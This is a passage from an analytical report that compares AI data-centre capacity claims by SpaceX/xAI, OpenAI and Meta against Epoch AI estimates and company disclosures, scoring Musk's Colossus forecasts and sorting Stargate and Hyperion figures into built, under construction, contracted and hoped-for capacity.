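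GPU counts support this explanation. According to the headline of *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026), published on 25 September, the additions would bring the total to nearly 1.44 million, so SpaceX had about 780,000 at the time. Epoch AI's late-November estimate for Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 584,000 Blackwell GPUs. With the 220,000 at Colossus 1, the total is 804,000, so the November estimate seems to reflect roughly what SpaceX had in September. Colossus 2 is probably larger now. If the company did reach nearly 2 GW in October, up to 1.6 GW could be at Colossus 2, which is about 1.3 times Epoch AI's current estimate and still within its stated error.

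One mismatch depends on how SpaceX defines "all-in" draw. The table assumes that it includes the switches outside the servers. If it covers only the servers, Colossus 2 contributes 0.83 GW in June instead of 0.95 GW, and the sum falls about 0.17 GW short of the reported total. SpaceX would then have had about 85,000 more GPUs installed than Epoch AI had counted. The prospectus figures for each cluster look like server power, but the company totals fit IT power better, so it is hard to tell which definition SpaceX used.

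In H100-equivalents, the two sites together come to about 1.7 million on Epoch AI's latest estimate, a little over 3% of Musk's 50 million.

### Common mistakes

Most of the conflicting figures for Memphis come from a few errors:

- Counting chips as running once they have been delivered or installed. Morales's headline describes the 1.44 million GPUs as "in operation", but also mentions a 1.2 GW power plant that SpaceX is still building to bring the systems fully online.
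- Counting cooling or power equipment as compute. In September 2025 Colossus 2 had chillers for about 200 MW and no working chips. By January 2026 a large new cooling array was almost complete, yet Epoch AI left its estimate at 239 MW until April.
- Treating facility power as IT power. At Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4, Colossus 2's 1,246 MW of IT power becomes about 1,740 MW of facility power. That happens to be close to SpaceX's 1.7 GW of nameplate compute, but the nameplate figure covers the whole company and excludes cooling. The error can also distort rankings. New Carlisle has 1,037 MW of IT power, or about 1,244 MW of facility power at the hyperscaler factor of 1.2, which would make it look as big as Colossus 2.
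- Adding capacity under construction to capacity in use. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 GW under construction across SpaceX's sites in early November, more than twice what the company had installed at the end of September.
- Using an old figure without its date. On 19 July 2026 Fortune (2026) put the two Colossus sites at about 1 GW, which matches the March total. SpaceX had reached 1.4 GW by the end of June.

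## Scoring xAI's earlier compute claims

Musk has been forecasting the size of xAI's data centres since spring 2024, and enough deadlines have passed to check his forecasts. The table below lists each claim's size, date and deadline, along with the earliest outside evidence that the full amount was running. Most of the promised amounts did arrive eventually, so size and timing are scored separately to distinguish capacity that was built late from capacity that was never built.

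Some of the claims are vaguely worded, so for scoring, "summer 2025" ends on 22 September and "a few months" means at most six. Where Musk gave a figure in gigawatts without saying what it measured, the table assumes facility power, which makes his claim easiest to meet. Using Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 between facility power and IT power, 1 GW of facility power corresponds to about 714 MW of IT power.

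| Claim | Made | Deadline | Running at the deadline | Full size reached | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | May 2024 | Autumn 2025 | About 200,000 H100s and H200s | September 2024 | A year early |
| About 300,000 B200s | June 2024 | Summer 2025 | 30,000 at most | April to June 2026, counting B300s | 6 to 9 months late |
| Colossus 1 doubles to 200,000 GPUs | 2 September 2024 | "A few months" | 200,000 | 17 February 2025 | 5.5 months, just inside |
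| A million GPUs at Colossus 2 | Before 2026 | None | No deadline | Not by late November 2026 | No score |
| 550,000 GB200s and GB300s at Colossus 2 | July 2025 | Soon | 110,000 at launch in October 2025 | June to November 2026 | 11 to 16 months after the claim |
| 1 GW operating at Colossus 2 | 17 January 2026 | Same day | About 0.33 GW | April to June 2026 | 3 to 5 months late |
| 1.5 GW at Colossus 2 | 17 January 2026 | April 2026 | 0.7 to 1.3 GW | June to November 2026 | 1.5 to 7 months late |

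The ranges are there because Epoch AI dates a site's growth in steps, and the claim came true somewhere between two of them.

### The first 200,000 chips

Musk first made the 100,000-chip forecast in a pitch to investors. Datacenter Dynamics, a trade publication relaying a report by The Information, wrote that he wanted the cluster running by autumn 2025 and noted that he often missed tight deadlines. xAI was then thought to be renting about 16,000 H100s from Oracle. In June 2024 Musk shortened the timeline to "a few months". SDxCentral, another trade site, wrote that xAI would most likely start with a much smaller cluster and expand it later.

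Both were too cautious. On 2 September Musk announced that the 100,000 H100s had come online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish", in a post quoted in Hetzner's *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the start of construction at 24 April, which makes the build time 131 days.

The outside evidence for that September date is thin, since Epoch AI uses the day of Musk's own post. The local utility expected the site to draw up to 150 MW, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 139 MW of IT power but doesn't show that the chips were running. Even on the most sceptical reading, though, Musk beat the original deadline. On 16 September 2025, before autumn had begun, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) described a fully operational site with about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s.

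His September 2024 post also promised to double the cluster to 200,000 GPUs, including 50,000 H200s, "in a few months". Hetzner took this to mean that 50,000 H200s, each about twice as powerful as an H100, would double the site's compute. Measured in H100e, though, they would have increased it by only half. xAI ended up adding 50,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. Epoch AI dates the full 200,000 to 17 February 2025, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. That was five and a half months after the post, which is a stretch for "a few", but the size was exactly as promised. Anthropic later rented the whole site and gave similar figures of over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW.

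### Blackwell chips at Colossus 2

In the same June 2024 post, Musk wrote that the next big step "would probably be" 300,000 B200s the following summer. SDxCentral estimated that the GPUs alone would cost at least $9 billion, while xAI had just raised $6 billion.

By the end of summer 2025 xAI had installed a tenth of that number, the 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1, and even those may not have been running. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the site by 67,000 H100e from mid-September to early November, nearly the equivalent of all 30,000, because xAI had removed some of the chillers before a new substation was ready. The first cluster at Colossus 2 brought the company's Blackwell total to 140,000 in October, and the total reached 250,000 by early April 2026 and 470,000 by mid-June. About 330,000 of those were GB300s, which use the newer B300. It seems fair to count them toward the target because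 the B300 is a better chip, although on a literal reading xAI never reached 300,000 B200s. In either case, xAI missed its date.

In July 2025 Musk gave a figure for Colossus 2 itself. According to Chang and Hsiao, in *xAI's significant expansion in AI computing capabilities sparks concerns over energy supply*, the site would "soon launch" with 550,000 GB200s and GB300s. It launched three months later with a fifth of that number. Whether that counts as a miss depends on whether he meant all 550,000 at once, and "soon" is too vague to score as a deadline. The site has since passed 550,000, probably by the end of September, and Epoch AI's late-November estimate is about 584,000 Blackwells.

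Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) correctly forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100 equivalents. That is almost exactly the computing power of 550,000 Blackwells.

The plan for a million GPUs is too vague to score. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) mentions it as an earlier prediction for Colossus 2 but gives no deadline.

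### The January 2026 gigawatt dispute

On 17 January 2026 Musk posted that Colossus 2 "is now operational", called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later Epoch AI replied, in a post reproduced by 3DTested, that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power "even in winter conditions". At roughly 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per GPU, that many would need nearly 1.2 GW of cooling. The site had about 350 MW, enough for about 160,000 GPUs.

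Based on a satellite image taken four days before Musk's post, Epoch AI estimated 239 MW of IT power, or about 335 MW for the whole facility, a third of what he claimed. Counting fans in satellite images is an inexact way to estimate power, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real cooling capacity can be up to twice its model's estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. But doubling the 350 MW estimate gives 700 MW, which is still less than Musk claimed.

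SpaceX's later figures support Epoch AI. The company reported 1.0 GW of nameplate compute across both Memphis sites at the end of March, ten weeks after the post. Colossus 1 accounted for 340 MW of that, which leaves about 660 MW at Colossus 2, or roughly 0.92 GW including cooling and losses. Colossus 2 was therefore still short of a gigawatt in March by either measure.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power between 6 April and 15 June. It had predicted May in its January reply. Colossus 2 took longer to reach 1 GW of IT power. Subtracting Colossus 1 from SpaceX's totals suggests that this happened between the end of June and the end of September.

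Musk promised to upgrade Colossus 2 to 1.5 GW in April, but it didn't reach that level until after mid-June, even measured by facility power. It is still unconfirmed whether it has reached 1.5 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 1,246 MW, although SpaceX forecasts nearly 2 GW company-wide at the end of October. If that forecast came true, Colossus 2 would be above 1.5 GW.

Whether Musk's claim to be first holds also depends on whether the gigawatt is measured in facility power or IT power. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana reached 910 MW of IT power by 23 March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). That is about 1.09 GW of facility power, so Amazon passed 1 GW on that measure before Colossus 2 did. But New Carlisle didn't pass 1 GW of IT power until October, by which time Colossus 2 almost certainly had.

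This is the worst entry in the table because Musk described something as already running when only about a third of it was. The other misses were forecasts that slipped.

### Five gigawatt forecasts, a year later

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would reach 1 GW of facility power, which gives a rough idea of how late large data centres usually are. The forecasts were based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and were not promises by the owners. Each date is the earliest at which Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1 GW, so some delay is likely.

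By late November 2026, only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had more than 1,000 MW of IT power. The forecasts were for facility power, however, so the other three sites were not necessarily late. Epoch AI puts hyperscalers' facility power at 1.2 times their IT power, so the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites need 833 MW of IT power to reach 1 GW of facility power. OpenAI's site in Abilene, where the ratio is about 1.43, needs about 700 MW.

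| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power needed | IT power, late November 2026 | Reached 1 GW | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 833 MW | 1,037 MW | By 23 March 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | 714 MW | 1,246 MW | April to June 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 833 MW | 636 MW | No, and no growth projected | Not applicable |
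| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 833 MW | 676 MW | Projected for July 2027 | 14 months |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 700 MW | 824 MW | About 1 November 2026 | 4 months |

None of the five was ahead of the forecast. Three have reached a gigawatt, one to four months late, and Colossus 2's delay was between those of the other two.

Abilene's date is an estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) cites Oracle's statement of 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Oracle gave no date for the other two, so Epoch AI inferred early November from how long an earlier building had taken. In April, Epoch AI had already pushed its date for those two back from July after Oracle said that only 200 MW was operating, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

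At the two sites still below 1 GW, part of the miss comes from Epoch AI correcting itself. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) has all four buildings operating since mid-June, three months after the forecast date, but puts them at only 636 MW of IT power, or about 760 MW for the facility. Microsoft seems to have finished a smaller site than Epoch AI expected. (With the usual error of a factor of 1.4, it could still be just over a gigawatt.)

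Prometheus is harder to judge because Epoch AI removed six buildings from its count in April, after an industry expert explained that they weren't part of the AI site. The site was also delayed. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes finished tent buildings that were still waiting in August for power from on-site gas plants. The conversion factor matters here too. At 1.4 instead of 1.2, the site would pass a gigawatt in January 2027, eight months late rather than fourteen.

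Even the measured figures can change later. In June 2026, Epoch AI put Prometheus at 680,000 H100e on 18 May, but by October it had lowered its figure for that day to 419,000. Another revision could eliminate a delay of a month or two in this comparison.

Colossus 2 was much faster to build than its rivals, even though it missed its dates. It went from land clearing to 1 GW of facility power in 13 to 16 months, against about 25 at New Carlisle and 29 at Abilene. Epoch AI noted that xAI had been projecting 12 months. Part of the advantage came from starting with existing buildings (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, 2026).

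*SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* reports that SpaceX compares its times of 122 and 91 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW site. This comparison somewhat overstates its speed advantage. New Carlisle and Abilene each took about 16 months from land clearing to their first working buildings, and New Carlisle's first buildings had almost 400 MW.

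### A pattern from two sites

Musk has predicted the size of xAI's build-outs much more accurately than their dates. xAI or SpaceX eventually built every quantity he set a deadline for, if his gigawatt figures meant facility power. But since Colossus 1, his dates have consistently been too early. The 300,000 Blackwells took about one and a half times as long as he had allowed, and the growth to 1.5 GW took one and a half to three times as long.

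SpaceX's prospectus was more accurate than Musk's posts. Epoch AI estimates that the company finished the Colossus 2 expansion described in the prospectus on time, by mid-June. Companies face legal liability for misleading investors in a prospectus, which is a reason to give such documents more weight than posts on X. Still, this is a single case, and the work was already well under way when the prospectus described it.

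Only five of the seven claims in the table have a specific deadline; one has none and another has only "soon". Those five concern two sites a few miles apart, and they aren't independent, because most of the missed dates depended on the same chips, cooling and turbines arriving at Colossus 2. One late project therefore accounts for nearly all the misses. The list probably looks worse than a complete one would, since striking claims get more press coverage than dull ones. None of these cases involved building at several distant sites at once. I'd treat "one and a half times as long" as a starting guess for SpaceX's next short-range deadline, and as weak evidence about anything several times larger.

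### Claims due around the end of 2026

Several more claims are about to come due.

| Claim | Made | Deadline | Latest figure | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 GW company-wide | August 2026 | End of 2026 | 1.7 GW on 30 September | Over 0.3 GW |
| 2.5 to 3 GW company-wide | October 2026 | End of 2026 | 1.7 GW on 30 September | 0.8 to 1.3 GW |
| 1.2 million Blackwells at Colossus 2 | September 2026 | End of 2026 | About 584,000 in late November | About 616,000 |
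| Power at Colossus 2 about doubles | Early December 2026 | 30 days later | 1,246 MW of IT power in late November | About 1,250 MW |

The August forecast, from the call transcript published by SpaceX (2026), looks likely to be met, because the company expected to be close to 2 GW by the end of October. The October range is harder to reach because it requires adding 0.8 to 1.3 GW in one quarter, about three to four times what SpaceX added in the quarter before.

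The chip target is harder still. It matches Morales's headline figure of nearly 1.44 million GPUs company-wide, less the 220,000 at Colossus 1. At Epoch AI's ratio of power to chips, 1.2 million Blackwells need about 2.6 GW of IT power, and Colossus 1 brings the total to 2.9 GW. SpaceX could therefore finish the year at 2.5 GW, inside its forecast, with only about a million Blackwells at Colossus 2. (If nameplate compute leaves out the switches, 1.2 million chips would fit into a company total of about 2.6 GW.)

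xAI would also have to install GPUs faster. Adding 660,000 between late September and the end of the year means about 200,000 a month, the rate Musk gave on the October call. But growing from 1.7 to nearly 2 GW in October takes only about 140,000 GPUs, so xAI would have to add about 260,000 a month in November and December.

SpaceX's early-December claim seems to restate the same target, since doubling 1,246 MW gives enough IT power for about 1.17 million Blackwells. But the claim could refer only to turbines and grid supply, in which case computing capacity would not have to double. In August, Epoch AI projected only 1,531 MW for late February 2027, though that was before Musk announced two more sites for Colossus 2.

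Those sites, Gun Range and Spam, are in Southaven and due by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues expect Gun Range to take about four months. They report that no data hall had gone up at SpaceX's newest sites by 14 September, so if Gun Range was one of them, a four-month build would finish in mid-January at the earliest.

A building may also be finished before its chips arrive. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected MiniHard, another new building at Colossus 2, to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after its frame started going up in March. SpaceX's total for all its sites rose by only 0.3 GW in the third quarter, so MiniHard was probably not full by the end of September.

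## OpenAI's Stargate and Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion

OpenAI and Meta also announce their computing plans in gigawatts, and their headline numbers include both working data centres and ones that nobody has begun to build. This capacity falls into four groups. It is built if the chips are running or ready to run, and under construction if work is visible on the ground. It is contracted if someone has signed for it, whether or not a building exists. All other capacity is hoped for, even if a company has included it in a memo to investors.

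### What Stargate promised, and who owns it

Stargate began in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture between OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. gentic.news lists a fourth partner, the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. In OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company describes its January pledge as "securing" 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. That works out at $50 billion a gigawatt, enough to pay for chips as well as buildings. (Epoch AI assumes $38 billion for both.)

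Stargate began as a single venture, but by April 2026 the name had become a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). OpenAI makes a separate deal for each site and mostly rents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven US sites. According to the 2025 announcements, Oracle will own the hardware at five of them and SoftBank at the other two. A firm called Lancium owns the campus at the flagship site in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe, a data-centre builder, put up the eight buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computers for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*.

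In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer defended this approach in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), writing that the company keeps its balance sheet light by "partnering rather than owning" and commits money in stages as demand appears. The approach suits a company that expects about $36 billion of revenue in 2026. But it means several companies have to deliver before OpenAI gets any compute, and OpenAI has left itself room to slow down.

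### What OpenAI has running

Of the seven sites, only Abilene is in operation. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put it at 824 MW of IT power and about a million H100e, at a cost of $31.2 billion. Each of its eight buildings has 103 MW and roughly 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. Oracle has confirmed only six of the buildings, which total 618 MW. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model in April 2026, at Abilene when probably only two buildings were working.

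Most of OpenAI's compute is outside Abilene. Friar gives the company's total as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, roughly tripling each year. At the end of 2025 Abilene had 206 MW of IT power, or about 0.3 GW including cooling and losses, so it supplied at most a sixth of the total. Much of the rest was probably in Microsoft data centres, since Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user of several, including some already running in 2025.

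Friar didn't specify whether the figures were for IT power or facility power. If 1.9 GW is facility power, the IT power could be as low as 1.3 GW. She also didn't say whether the figures were year-end totals or averages. Readers usually take them as year-end totals, which fits a company describing how much capacity it has.

### The sites under construction

Epoch AI's April 2026 review put the combined facility power capacity of the seven US sites at over 9 GW. Abilene accounts for 1.2 GW of that. The table shows the other six sites as they stood in the spring.

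| Site | Builder | Planned facility power | Main power source | Progress by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Roof going onto the first of ten buildings |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 GW | On-site, type unknown | Steel frame and roof of the first building |
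| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 GW | Grid | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 GW | Grid | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Under 0.3 GW | Probably grid | Some cleared land |

Epoch AI expected the first five to be complete at the end of 2028 and gave no date for Lordstown, which is mainly a factory for AI servers. If those dates hold, none of the five campuses would be finished in 2027, although some buildings should open earlier.

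Shackelford County is the furthest along. Vantage planned to hand over its first building in late 2026, and Epoch AI projected in mid-2026 that about 310,000 H100e would be working there at the start of January 2027. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that on 19 November Texas approved 620 gas engines for the campus's power plant, with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW. The previous permit covered 210 engines and 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. The new total is almost 30% above the planned 2 GW, though the permit doesn't guarantee that the engines will be delivered.

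The New Mexico site should end up larger than Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico site will have 1,750 MW of IT power in 2028, compared with 1,531 MW for Colossus 2 in 2027. The Emirati company G42 is building a Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, which Epoch AI projected would have about 250,000 H100e by December 2026 and two million by the start of 2028.

### The 10 GW that OpenAI has "surpassed"

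On 29 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed its 10 GW goal more than three years early and had added over 3 GW in the previous 90 days. Bloomberg explained that these figures referred to signed contracts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* attributes 2 GW of the recent additions to Amazon. A week before the announcement, Oracle had put the working capacity at Abilene at 200 MW.

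So OpenAI met the goal if "securing" means signing deals. If the 2025 pledge meant 10 GW of working data centres, it can't be fully judged until the end of the decade. By late November 2026, 22 months after the announcement, the US Stargate sites had about 1.2 GW of facility power running, about 12% of the 10 GW.

OpenAI signed its largest lease in August, for about 8 GW of IT power on the grounds of a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. The first 800 MW should be available in 2028, and construction is due to continue until 2032. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the figure as 10 GW because the project includes at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure. Eight gigawatts of IT power plus another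 25% for cooling and losses comes to 10 GW.

OpenAI will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, and other companies will carry the cost until then. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the land, power and buildings behind the first 4.25 GW. It has an option to support another 3.8 GW, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*. If OpenAI abandoned the lease and SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would reportedly cover the loss, up to $105 billion. The size of that guarantee suggests that OpenAI's promise to pay rent for 20 years wasn't enough for the people financing the project.

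The Ohio deal is therefore a real contract, but its timetable is uncertain because OpenAI makes development conditional on permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing. Epoch AI includes planned sites in its rankings only after construction has started. On 6 November, the largest planned data centre in those rankings was a 2.3 GW Microsoft site in Wisconsin, so Epoch wasn't yet counting 8 GW in Ohio.

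Adding the Ohio lease to the April figure gives more than 18 GW under contract in the United States. This is the best available total, but it is rough because OpenAI didn't specify whether the first 10 GW was IT power or facility power.

The local utility is to supply OpenAI's Project Camellia in Georgia with 3.2 GW of electricity in phases between 2028 and 2032. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) points out that this is a power supply for an unfinished project, not computing capacity. The utility may cut the supply by up to 1 GW when demand is high, so OpenAI can count on only 2.2 GW at those times.

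### Deals with chip makers and clouds

OpenAI has separate agreements for chips, also measured in gigawatts. Its 2025 partnership with Nvidia was for 10 GW of systems, with the first phase due in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin chips. OpenAI said then that Nvidia "intends to invest" up to $100 billion as the systems were deployed, which is weaker than a commitment. Nvidia has since put its existing and planned commitments with OpenAI at about 12 GW, according to DataCenterNews. In October 2025 OpenAI also agreed to deploy roughly 6 GW of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, Fortune (2025) reported.

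These figures can't be added to the 18 GW, because chips need buildings and both sets of announcements can describe the same capacity. The Ohio campus will contain only Nvidia chips, so its 8 GW probably accounts for much of Nvidia's 12 GW. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TensorWave, a smaller cloud provider, agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 MW of AMD's MI455X chips over six years. That is new cloud capacity for OpenAI, but it may also be the first 8% of AMD's 6 GW.

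### What OpenAI has cut, and what it hopes for

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, but it gave up the expansion early in 2026 and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over an adjacent 900 MW site. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway. Stargate sites can therefore be cancelled after they are announced, although the contracted total has kept growing.

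In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, which it presented as a more moderate target. A July presentation for a computing deal put the figure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that the later number includes infrastructure and may cover more than the first. So part of the 43% increase may come from a change in what is counted.

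People inside the company have worried about money too. Quartz (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported in April that Friar had told colleagues OpenAI might be unable to honour future computing contracts if revenue growth didn't pick up. In July, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), by Friar, said that technical and commercial milestones help decide when projects advance. This is sensible management, but it makes the later gigawatts depend on sales.

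Politics may affect OpenAI's build-out in the near term. After the US elections on 3 November 2026, OpenAI executives discussed whether to revise their capacity expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Candidates who favoured restrictions on data centres had won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where OpenAI has some of its largest projects. The incoming Texas governor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised during the campaign to pause all data-centre permits. OpenAI had announced no cuts when the report appeared.

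OpenAI's larger targets go well beyond the capacity it has signed for. In an April 2026 memo, it told investors that it planned to reach 30 GW by 2030. taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports that OpenAI had by then identified over 8 GW and had another 14 GW in sight. That left about 8 GW with no known source, though the Ohio lease may since have filled that gap. To go from 1.9 GW to 30 GW by the end of 2030, OpenAI would have to grow about 75% a year. That is well below its recent tripling, but each year's growth now requires far more construction.

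Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested much larger figures. Inside the company he proposed 250 GW by 2033, about a third of peak US power consumption, according to The Information's *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?* In October 2025 he posted that OpenAI would like to be able to add 1 GW a week (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*). Like Musk's "billions" of H100e, these figures come without a list of sites, and the weekly target also has no date.

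### Meta's Prometheus

Prometheus, in Ohio, is Meta's first site on this scale. Meta owns the chips and uses them itself, so the arrangement is much simpler than Stargate's. Epoch AI put it at 676 MW of IT power and 770,000 H100e in late November 2026, which makes it the fourth-largest by power of the AI data centres Epoch tracks.

The rest of the site is waiting largely for electricity from its gas plants, so Epoch AI doesn't expect the site to reach 1 GW of facility power until July 2027.

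In mid-2026, Epoch AI's data listed Prometheus as the world's largest AI data centre by computing power on 28 May, with 760,000 H100 equivalents, and projected that it would reach a million by October. Epoch AI later lowered its May figures, under which Prometheus would have been well behind Amazon's New Carlisle site at the time. Prometheus apparently did not reach 760,000 until the autumn.

### Hyperion, and who pays for it

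Meta's bigger project is Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta announced it at the end of 2024 with a $10 billion budget. By October 2025 the plan was for 2 GW and $27 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta扩建路易斯安那州AI数据中心，总投资超500亿算力达5吉瓦* (2026). In July 2026 Meta expanded the plan again, to 5 GW and over $50 billion.

Outside investors are financing much of the 2 GW stage. In October 2025 Meta put the campus into a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% and Meta holds 20%. Meta will lease the buildings for an initial four years, with options to extend. It also guaranteed the investors a capped payment if it leaves and the campus has lost value. Meta can give this guarantee itself, whereas Nvidia gives a similar one on OpenAI's behalf in Ohio.

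Hyperion's $50 billion budget can't include most of the chips. *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a baseline infrastructure budget, which is consistent with Epoch AI's rate of $12 billion a gigawatt for land, buildings and utilities. If the 5 GW is facility power, about 4.2 GW is left for computing hardware, and at that rate the land, buildings and utilities would cost $50 billion. Servers and networking would add about $108 billion. Comparing Hyperion's $50 billion with Stargate's $500 billion therefore makes Meta's project look much smaller than it is.

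No chips are running at Hyperion yet. Epoch AI projects 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028, or just under 2 GW of facility power, so the construction it is tracking matches the 2 GW plan. The other 3 GW is still at the planning stage. Meta has raised its budget and bought about 1,400 more acres, and in March 2026 the utility Entergy asked regulators to approve gas plants, solar farms and storage totalling 4.5 GW. *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心* gives 2036 as the completion date for the full campus.

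According to 李, Meta has promised to pay for the construction of ten Entergy generating plants to power Hyperion, and to help fund 2.5 GW of renewable energy, battery storage and about 240 miles of transmission lines. 金融界 mentions seven new gas plants, which may be the ones needed for the expansion. These commitments make Hyperion more credible than a gigawatt target alone would, but Entergy still has to build the plants.

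### Meta's wider plans

Meta also has AI data centres beyond Prometheus and Hyperion. Epoch AI's mid-2026 data includes four, in Jeffersonville, Kuna, Rosemount and Temple, with roughly 170,000 to 200,000 H100e each, though some of those figures were projections. Together, the figures add up to about as much computing power as Prometheus has now. The website that published 李's article reported a few days earlier that Meta also planned its first Canadian data centre, at a cost of around $10 billion.

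Like OpenAI, Meta has a 6 GW agreement with AMD, according to The Information. Most of those chips will need space that Meta hasn't finished building. Prometheus and the 2 GW stage of Hyperion add up to about 2.3 GW of IT power, so even if Meta filled both with AMD chips, more than half of the order would need space elsewhere.

### Sorting the numbers

| Headline number | What it measures | Status in late November 2026 |
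|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1.9 GW | All its compute in 2025 | Built |
| Abilene, 824 MW | IT power | Built, with 618 MW confirmed by Oracle |
| Other US Stargate sites, about 8 GW | Facility power, mostly due by the end of 2028 | Under construction, mostly at an early stage in April |
| OpenAI, over 10 GW | US capacity signed for by April 2026 | Contracted |
| Pike County, 8 GW | IT power by 2032 | Contracted, with conditions |
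| Project Camellia, 3.2 GW | Electricity supply from 2028 to 2032 | Contracted |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 12 GW | Nvidia systems | Partly contracted, partly planned |
| AMD and OpenAI, 6 GW | AMD chips | Contracted |
| OpenAI, 30 GW by 2030 | All its compute | Hoped for beyond what it has signed |
| OpenAI, 250 GW by 2033 | All its compute | Hoped for |
| Prometheus, 676 MW | IT power | Built |
| Hyperion, first 2 GW | Facility power in 2028 | Under construction |
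| Hyperion, other 3 GW | Capacity by 2036 | Planned, with land and some power arrangements |
| AMD and Meta, 6 GW | AMD chips | Contracted |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some capacity two or three times. For instance, the 10 GW that OpenAI had signed for by April presumably includes most of the sites already under construction.

### How the promises compare with Musk's

The large Stargate and Hyperion projects are more credible than Musk's 2027 target, mainly because their schedules are slower. After its first 800 MW in 2028, the Ohio campus would have to grow by about 1.8 GW a year to be complete in 2032. Meta has a decade to bring Hyperion to 5 GW. Musk wants to add 10 GW in 2027 alone. SpaceX builds faster than its rivals, but its advantage in speed is far smaller than the difference between these schedules.

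OpenAI's progress is also easier to confirm from sources other than the company itself. Oracle told its investors how much of Abilene it had delivered, and Texas published a permit for the Shackelford County engines. Neither disclosure guarantees the dates, since large data centres commonly run a few months late.

SpaceX reports its total compute more clearly than OpenAI does. It publishes nameplate compute every quarter and defines the measure, while OpenAI's series has one loosely defined number a year. SpaceX also runs its own building programme, so Musk's forecast depends on fewer landlords and lenders. OpenAI's contracts are firmer commitments than a post on X, but some require it to pay only after another party has delivered, so they are good evidence that OpenAI wants the compute but weaker evidence of when it will have it.

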